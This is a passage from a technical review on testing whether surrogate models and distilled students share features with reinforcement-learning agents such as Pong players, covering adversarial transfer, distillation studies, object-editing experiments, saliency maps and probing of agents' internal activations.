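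A known copy can also fail the test. Tekgul and Asokan retrained a copy of the DQN Pong agent to resist small pixel changes. The copy kept its perfect score, but its agreement with the original fell to 0.04, and none of the ten masks identified it. The retraining had removed the weakness that the masks exploit. We can't tell from the masks whether the copy still follows the ball exactly as the original does. When the original had also been trained this way, retrained Pong copies agreed with it 84% to 89% of the time.

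None of these copies was made by imitation, which is how surrogates are made. Tekgul and Asokan tried to train imitators, but none played well. They cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which adversarial inputs made on an imitator transferred to the agent it had copied, provided both used the same learning algorithm.

### Students and their teachers

Distillation is closer to the surrogate's case, because the student learns only from the teacher's responses. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) distilled image classifiers in three ways. The first kind of student learned to match the teacher's class probabilities, and the second learned to match the activations in one of the teacher's middle layers. The third learned by a contrastive method, which makes the student's and teacher's late-layer activations similar for the same picture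 and dissimilar for pictures of different classes. The researchers also trained an independent student of the same design on the correct labels alone.

Ojha and colleagues then altered 5,000 test pictures to fool the teacher, kept the ones that did, and showed them to the students. The table gives the percentage of these that fooled each student. The first five rows use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the last three use CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes.

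| Teacher → student | Independent | Matched probabilities | Matched middle layer | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG19 → VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG19 → ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| ViT → ResNet18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| VGG19 → VGG11, pictures made against a ResNet18 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| WRN-40-2 → ShuffleNetV1 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 62.6 | 49.4 |
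| VGG13 → VGG8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| ResNet50 → MobileNetV2 | 36.6 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 46.1 |

In six of the eight rows, the teacher's adversarial pictures fooled every distilled student more often than the independent one. In the fifth row, which is a control, pictures made against a third network fooled all the VGG11 students about equally often, so distillation hadn't made them easier to fool in general. Greater accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, because Ojha and colleagues also distilled some students that were no more accurate than the independent one, and the teacher's pictures still fooled them more often.

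The exception is the ViT. Distillation from it raised the student's accuracy slightly but left the transfer rate almost unchanged. The ViT is a transformer, which relates patches of a picture to one another. All the students are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture.

Even where the effect exists, it is modest. The students that matched probabilities are the nearest to surrogates, and their transfer rates are between 1.0 and 1.6 times those of independent students. For ResNet50 and ResNet18, the rates are about 52% and 44%. If 52 of 100 pictures transfer, the likelihood ratio in favour of distillation is

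$$\left(\frac{52}{44}\right)^{52}\left(\frac{48}{56}\right)^{48}\approx 3.6$$

A hundred pictures therefore provide only weak evidence that one network learned from the other, even though it did.

Students can also inherit traits that people can name, such as reduced sensitivity to colour. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on randomly recoloured pictures, and it then gave a picture and its recoloured version the same class 92.5% of the time. An independent student did so 71.3% of the time. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reached 82.1%, although it saw no recoloured pictures in training. A student of an ordinary teacher reached only 74.0%. With stronger recolouring, the same kind of distillation raised consistency from 60.8% to 75.3% when the teacher was convolutional, but only to 62.5% when it was a transformer.

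They explain this inheritance with a simple case. Suppose teacher and student both compute a weighted sum of m inputs plus a constant. Many weighted sums can produce the right labels, but a student that matches the teacher's exact output on m + 1 suitably varied examples must have the teacher's own weights and constant, so it responds like the teacher to every other input as well.

The condition on the examples fails in exactly the case that makes Pong difficult. Let u be the ball's height and v the opponent's, and suppose that the agent's output is u. If the two heights are equal on every logged screen, a student that computes

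$$wu+(1-w)v$$

matches the agent perfectly for any w. It could follow the ball, the opponent or a mixture. One screen with u = 20 and v = 80 settles the matter, because the agent's output is 20 and the student's is 20 only if w = 1.

### What distillation passes on

A student may resemble its teacher simply because both learned the task. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) measured how much of the resemblance comes from the teacher. It compared students with two controls, one trained on the labels alone and the other on the labels plus an uninformative "teacher" that rated all classes equally. The table shows how often each model's top prediction differed from the real teacher's. It gives the best result for the uninformative control, and the result for the student trained with a 90% weight on the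 real teacher's outputs.

| Task | Labels only | Uninformative teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered pictures | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Predicting characters in Shakespeare | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |

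In the first two rows, the real teacher made almost no difference. These teachers fitted their training labels nearly perfectly, so their outputs contained little beyond the labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues show why with the gradient for a wrong class k:

$$p_k^{\text{student}}-\alpha\,p_k^{\text{teacher}}$$

α is the weight on the teacher's outputs, and training pushes the expression towards zero. With α = 0.9, a teacher that gives the wrong class a probability of 0.001 moves the student towards 0.0009, which is almost the same as learning from the labels alone. If the teacher gives that class 0.30, the student moves towards 0.27.

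Distillation therefore raises the student's agreement with the teacher most where the teacher is wrong. On Shakespeare, agreement rose by up to about 10 percentage points in those cases, and by just over 2 points where the teacher was right. Part of this gap is expected because two competent models already agree on most cases that the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

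Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted an error by training a teacher on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". When prompted with "th", models trained without this teacher wrote "tha" about 106 times, presumably at the start of words such as "that". A student trained with a 90% weight on the teacher's outputs wrote it 436 times, close to the teacher's 454. With a 10% weight, the student wrote it 106 times, about the same as models trained without the teacher.

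An agent's mistakes and odd habits are a good test of a surrogate. Any reasonable Pong player moves towards a ball that is about to pass its paddle, so a surrogate could predict that move without having learned anything particular about this agent. A useful check would be to train an agent to always move up when a certain mark appears on the screen, then see whether the surrogate learns the habit and whether the transfer test detects it.

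### Trees that imitate networks

Convolutional networks and transformers both take pixels as input and combine them through many layers of weighted sums, yet distillation between them didn't pass on the teacher's weaknesses. A tree that receives sprite positions has much less in common with a convolutional network, so it should be even less likely to inherit the network's weaknesses. The tree also learns only from the agent's chosen actions, which contain less information than the probabilities that Ojha and colleagues trained their student networks to match.

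Testing a sprite-based tree with faint pixel changes would reveal more about the sprite finder than about features shared by the tree and the agent. Sieusahai and Guzdial's procedure groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into sprites, so a slight change to every pixel could break the ball into dozens of them. The tree's prediction might then change for a reason unrelated to the agent. If the faint change leaves the sprites intact, the prediction will stay the same.

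Moving whole objects avoids this problem and still allows a comparison between copies and independent models. A researcher could train six agents separately on the same game, fit a tree to each, and use each tree to find edits to the same starting screens, moving similar objects similar distances. The researcher would then show every edit to the first agent. Edits from its own tree might change its action 80% of the time. If edits from the other five trees do so 78% of the time, the first tree has probably captured only what matters to players of this game in general. If they do so only 40% of the time, it has captured something particular to this agent.

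If the gap were small, the successful transfers wouldn't show that the tree learned anything from this agent in particular. The tree could still be right, though, because all six agents may follow the ball.

### A guarantee that imitation will work

Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, prove that an attacker can always find a transferable adversarial input by imitation, under certain assumptions. The attacker wants to fool a teacher T near a chosen picture x but can see only its output probabilities. The attack runs in rounds:

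1. Train a student on a few pictures, using the teacher's probabilities as targets.
2. Find a picture close to x that fools the student.
3. Show it to the teacher. If the teacher chooses the same wrong class, the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise, add the picture and the teacher's probabilities to the training set, retrain the student and try again.

The proof assumes that every student matches each of the teacher's probabilities to within ε/4 on its whole training set, and that the attacker can always fool the student. It also assumes that the difference between student and teacher changes no faster than a fixed rate β as the picture changes.

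All the attempted pictures lie within a fixed distance of x. If the attack kept failing forever, some of them would have to crowd together, so eventually a new picture z′ would land within ε/(4β) of an earlier one, z. The latest student S has already learned the teacher's answer at z. It follows that

$$\|S(z')-T(z')\|\;\le\;\|S(z)-T(z)\|+\beta\,\|z'-z\|\;<\;\frac{\varepsilon}{4}+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

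The published argument, slightly shortened, is that if the student's wrong class leads the others by more than ε, the teacher must choose it too. In the proof, ε is chosen after the final picture is found, but that picture depends on ε. To close this gap, the attack has to fool every student by at least some fixed margin.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a surrogate tree, because a tree's output jumps at its thresholds and so no fixed β exists. Lukyanov and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't cover teachers that output only their chosen class, which is all that Sieusahai and Guzdial recorded from their agents. Sieusahai and Guzdial's surrogate never learned from edits that failed to transfer, and this attack depends on such learning.

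Even where the theorem applies, it provides no evidence of shared features. The student only has to match the teacher's outputs in a small region around one picture, and the theorem doesn't restrict how it does so. In the experiments, simpler students needed fewer queries to the teacher. Against a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a 34-layer student needed 4,160 queries on average, an 18-layer student needed 530, and a very small network that started from ten pictures needed 33.

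After the first round, about 66% of the small student's adversarial pictures fooled the teacher, and the figure stayed between 66% and 74% over 19 rounds. A network trained on about ten pictures is very unlikely to have learned most of what the teacher learned. Random changes probably fooled the teacher less often, since an attack based on random search needed 368 queries, but a direct comparison with random changes of the same size would have been more convincing.

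### Transfer as a similarity score

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turn transfer into a measure of how similar two networks are. Take the set X of pictures that networks A and B both classify correctly. For each picture x with correct class y, make one adversarial version against A, called x_A, and one against B, called x_B. The score is

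$$\text{SAT}(A,B)=\ln\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\;\frac{100}{2|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\ne y]+\mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\ne y]\Big)\right\}$$

The second expression in the braces is the transfer rate in percent, averaged over both directions, and the small constant ε_s avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If every attack transfers, the score is ln 100, or about 4.6. Because the score averages the two directions, rates of 60% and 10% give the same score as 35% both ways, although a surrogate test depends only on transfer from the surrogate to the agent.

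Hwang and colleagues applied the score to 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy, between 79% and 83%. They also compared networks of a single design that differed only in training. The table gives average scores, with transfer rates in brackets.

| What differs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
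| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average over all pairs of the 69 designs was 2.73, or about 15%. In a further analysis, the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, contributed most to the differences.

About two-thirds of the attacks transfer between networks with different starting weights, even though none of these networks is a copy of another. A high score can therefore come from a shared design and training method, without any copying. This could also explain why Tekgul and Asokan needed a special search to tell copies from independent agents. A tree and a network have almost nothing in common in their design, so a low score would be expected even if both responded to the ball in the same way.

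Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of similarity to check the score against. They test it indirectly by averaging the outputs of two networks, which should help more if the networks make different mistakes. Across 2,346 pairs, averaging reduced errors more when the networks were scored as less similar, but the correlation was only −0.32, so the score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in error reduction.

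The evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer better between networks that are more alike internally. Ojha and colleagues found that distillation between two ResNets made their internal activations more alike and increased the transfer of attacks between them. When they distilled a transformer into a ResNet, the activations stayed dissimilar except at the output, and in their test with another transformer, transfer hardly changed. But Klause and Bunzel (2025) found no consistent correlation between how similar networks were internally and how well attacks transferred between them. A transfer rate therefore doesn't reliably show whether two models compute their answers in the same way.

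## Changing one object at a time and looking inside the agent

Transfer is an indirect way to find out what an agent depends on. Researchers can also change one part of the screen and watch how the agent responds, or search its network for a quantity such as the ball's position. Neither method needs a surrogate's adversarial inputs, so researchers can use the results as an independent check on the surrogate's explanation.

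### Maps of what matters on the screen

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, are the most common tool. To make one, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small spot on the screen, measure how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this for spots five pixels apart. Let I be the newest frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it. The agent then sees

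$$I'=(1-M)\odot I+M\odot A$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The network gives each action a score, zₐ, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The importance of the spot is

$$S=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\big(z_a(I)-z_a(I')\big)^2$$

S can be large even if the blur has no effect on the agent's choice. If the blur raises the scores of all six Pong actions by 1, S is 3, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out a similar ambiguity in agents like DQN, whose outputs reflect both how good the current state of the game is and how good each action is. They compared five kinds of saliency map on four games and concluded that which kind is best depends on the situation.

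Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents whose features they knew. They trained some imitators on screens where a row of pixels at the top indicated an expert's most likely action, and others on screens where those pixels were random. They couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly differed in all three games. They also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout. The share who said that the agent trained with random pixels had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% before they saw the maps to 58.1% afterwards.

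Greydanus and colleagues' map for a strong Pong agent is harder to interpret. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle. They suggest that the ball moves so predictably that the agent hardly needs to check it in each frame. Their agents have a memory, and the method blurs only the newest frame, so an agent could follow the ball using earlier frames without the map showing it. Once the agent had hit a shot that the opponent couldn't return, the map centred on the ball, even though the point was already decided.

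### Testing the maps by moving objects

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers use saliency maps and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims with Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can edit the objects directly.

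In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The saliency map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the wall and tunnel sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. But it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

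Atrey and colleagues also tested a claim about Amidar, a maze game in which the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. They froze the score, replaced it with random numbers, kept resetting it to zero, or made it count down. Every edit changed how much reward the agent collected over time, typically because the agent died early. The highlight on the score hardly changed, and its changes correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27).

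The last claim was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it. Moving enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on how strongly the map highlighted them, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

In the tunnel and enemy tests, the researchers measured the map and not the agent's actions, so the results show that the maps don't support the claims, but the claims could still be true. The agent may avoid nearby enemies for reasons the map doesn't show. The score test is more informative because it measured the effect on the agent. It shows that an agent can depend on digits that have no effect on the game, so a surrogate that doesn't take the score as an input would miss something this agent uses.

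### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-studied single-object edit changes Pong's opponent. Delfosse and colleagues discovered the reliance on the opponent's paddle by reading a decision tree. They had trained a small network to play from a list of objects and their relations, then distilled it into the tree. In one state, the tree's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They suspect that the opponent's paddle is a more reliable guide than the ball because the game draws the ball with a flicker.

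When they hid the opponent, this tree fell to the level of random play, just as their agent trained on pixels did. Neither model had learned from the other, so this is good evidence that a readable model and a pixel agent can independently learn to depend on the same object. Scores in normal Pong did not reveal this dependence. The tree scored 17.2 and the pixel agent scored 16.4, while another tree that never received the opponent's position scored 17.5.

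Hiding an object creates a screen that the agent has never seen. *HackAtari* describes a gentler edit, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and follows the ball again only once the agent has hit it back. Each object looks normal, and the edit breaks only the link between the opponent's vertical position and the ball's. Agents trained with PPO on normal Pong scored 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 in the edited one. Agents trained on the edited game scored 18.1 in it, so the edit had not made the game too hard.

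Blüml and colleagues repeated the test with agents trained with six methods. These included C51, i-DQN and M-DQN, which are variants of DQN, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many games in parallel.

| Training method | Normal Pong | Opponent stops after each return |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

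A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a score of −15 means the agent won about 6. Random play scores about −20 in the edited game. Most of these agents therefore still won a few points and may well use the ball to some extent.

IMPALA lost far less than the other agents. Blüml and colleagues suggest that either its network or its training method could be the reason. Their appendix describes the PPO agents as having the same style of image network as IMPALA, which would suggest the training method is the reason, but the main text describes the PPO network differently. Whatever the cause, two agents that play the same game can depend on different objects. A surrogate that correctly explains the DQN agent's behavior by the opponent's paddle could be wrong about the IMPALA agent.

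### Edits in other games

Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to 16 other games. The table shows some of the scores before and after.

| Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: blocks all red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

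In Breakout, new colours in general don't confuse these agents much, but recolouring the paddle and ball does. The edit recolours both, so it can't show which of them matters. A surrogate that receives only positions and velocities would play the same as before, because its inputs wouldn't change. Even if such a surrogate correctly describes the agent as following the ball, the agent's feature is narrower than "the ball's height" and closer to "the height of a spot with this brightness".

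The researchers intended 15 of the edits to make games easier, or at least no harder, and tested them on people. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, while IMPALA's fell by more than half in 10. Greater difficulty therefore doesn't explain most of the drops in the agents' scores.

A drop in score still doesn't always show what an agent looks at. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her child while monkeys attack her. When the researchers removed the monkeys and other dangers, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points. Removing the monkeys takes away those points, so the agent would score nothing even if it perceived every object correctly.

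### Editing the agent and its surrogate together

The same edits can test a surrogate. The experimenter moves one object, gives the new screen to the agent and the new positions to the surrogate, and records whether each responds. The table shows invented counts for a Pong agent that mainly follows the opponent's paddle and a surrogate that mainly follows the ball. The experimenter moved only the opponent's paddle on each of 200 screens.

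| | Agent's action changes | Agent's action stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's prediction changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Surrogate's prediction stays the same | 118 | 62 | 180 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The 12 screens on which both models change are not good evidence that both depend on the paddle. The surrogate changes on 10% of all screens and the agent on 65%, so about 13 joint changes would occur by chance if the two were unrelated. Only a count well above 13 would support shared dependence.

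On 8 screens, only the surrogate's output changes. If this number were large, the surrogate would be relying on a feature that the agent doesn't use. A few such cases may come from thresholds overfitted to the tree's training data.

On 118 screens, the edit changes the agent's action but not the surrogate's prediction, so either the surrogate has missed something or the edit has confused the agent. If moving an irrelevant object by the same distance changes the agent's action on only 10 of the 200 screens, confusion explains little of the result.

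The 62 screens on which neither model changes its action are the hardest to interpret. Both models may ignore the paddle there, or the move may have been too small to call for a different action. The edit may also have failed. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50, and *HackAtari* explains that the game immediately overwrites anything written to cell 50. Anyone who edited that cell would wrongly conclude that neither model uses the paddle, so experimenters need to check the picture as well as the memory.

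A test limited to edits that change the surrogate's output would cover only the top row, where the agent's output changes on 12 of 20 screens (60%). It would leave out the screens where the surrogate's output stays the same, and the agent's changes slightly more often on those (66%). Repeating the full table for each object would show which parts of the explanation are right. For this pair, most of the changes caused by editing the ball should fall in the surrogate-only cell.

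### Where single-object edits fall short

Changing only one thing is hard. Atrey and colleagues call an edit "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant properties. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. The 2021 swaps could have this problem on a larger scale because they could replace several sprites at once.

The agent may also never have seen the edited scenes in training. If moving only the opponent's paddle changes the agent's action, the agent responds to the paddle on that screen. But it might still rely on the ball in ordinary play and respond to the paddle only when the paddle is in an unusual place. Keeping the edits small and using positions that occur in real games makes this less likely.

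An agent's action can also depend on a combination of objects. Suppose an agent moves up only if both the ball and the opponent's paddle are above its own paddle. When both are below, moving either one alone changes nothing, so the agent would seem to ignore both. Moving them together would reveal the dependence. Pong's five objects form only 10 pairs, but 50 objects form 1,225, and testing some agents may require editing three or more objects at once.

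Most tasks have no simulator that researchers can edit this freely, which is the biggest practical limit. Atrey and colleagues suggest painting the change into the image instead, which takes more work. They also warn that repeated edits work poorly on agents with memory, which may remember earlier edits.

For robots that follow written instructions, editing the instruction can be easier than editing the scene. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, left the scene alone and asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, a model called π₀.₅ went for the new object 13.0% of the time and the original one 86.5% of the time. Three other models went for the new object less than 2% of the time. With real robots, π₀.₅ chose the new object 10.8% of the time. The models had evidently learned which object usually goes with each scene. A surrogate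 that explained their choices by the instruction would have seemed accurate until someone changed the instruction.

### Looking inside the agent

Shared computation, the strongest meaning of "the same features", requires evidence from inside the network. Researchers usually start with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property such as the ball's height from the network's activations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence:

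- **Weak decodability:** the probe works on data like its training data.
- **Strong decodability:** it still works after the experimenter has changed the property in the input.
- **Steerability:** changing the signal inside the network changes the network's actions.

Pong shows why the weakest level isn't enough. Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, so a probe that could find only the paddle's height would still explain 0.996², or 99.2%, of the variation in the ball's height. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied probes to two world models, networks that predict a game's next screens. In Pong, linear probes explained 97% and 98% of the variation in the ball's position. A network that encoded only the opponent could produce similar figures for the ball's height. Testing the probes on screens where the opponent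 has stopped would show whether the networks also encode the ball's height.

Breakout has no opponent, so its results are easier to trust. A probe explained about 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position in one of the models, while a probe on the raw pixels did worse than always guessing the average, so the network must have made the position easier to read. When the researchers shifted the network's activations in the directions found by the probes, its predictions changed correspondingly. As with edits to the screen, the control would be random shifts of the same size. A world model only predicts screens, so these results don't show how an agent chooses its actions.

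A network can encode a property without using it. Jiang and colleagues' probes accurately identified the newly requested object from the robot models' activations, although the robots usually went for the old one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this and the reverse in a network that counts objects in pictures. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects could change the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes were over 90% accurate, but replacing the activations no longer changed the answer.

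Editing activations can provide the strongest evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edited the activations of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. Probes found directions in the network's activations that correspond to parts of the agent's plan, such as never stepping on a certain square. Adding these directions changed the agent's behaviour over entire episodes, such as by steering it away from the shorter of two routes. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), similar edits changed a robot model's vertical movement and grip. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that the right direction generally depends on the robot's current state, so an edit that works in one scene may fail in another.

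Changing a feature inside the agent lets researchers compare the agent with a tree on more than inputs and outputs. Suppose a researcher finds the direction in a Pong agent's activations that represents the ball's height. They shift the activations along it to move the represented height from row 53 to row 20, then make the same change to the tree's input. If both models switch from "down" to "up" on many screens, the agent has an internal quantity that plays the same role as the tree's input. The two models would then share an interpretable step, though they would still work differently overall.

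The result might not carry over to another agent, because agents can evidently represent the same game very differently. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Pong agents whose image filters stayed at their random starting values. In a layer of 64 neurons just after the filters, these agents used only 1 to 3 neurons, or 5 to 11 with sticky actions, while agents with trainable filters used 55 to 64. But counting neurons can mislead. In a later layer, the agents with trainable filters used 51 neurons, but the activity of those neurons varied in only about 4 independent directions, compared with 10 to 14 for the agents with random filters.

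Internal edits, like edits to the screen, can create unnatural conditions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses constructed examples to show that an edit can produce the expected behaviour by activating a normally inactive pathway. For example, a Pong agent that normally follows the opponent might have a rarely used pathway for the ball. Pushing its activations far enough along the direction that represents the ball could then move the paddle, wrongly suggesting that the agent normally follows the ball. To reduce this risk, researchers can compare the edited activations with those from real screens and discard edits that fall outside the normal range.
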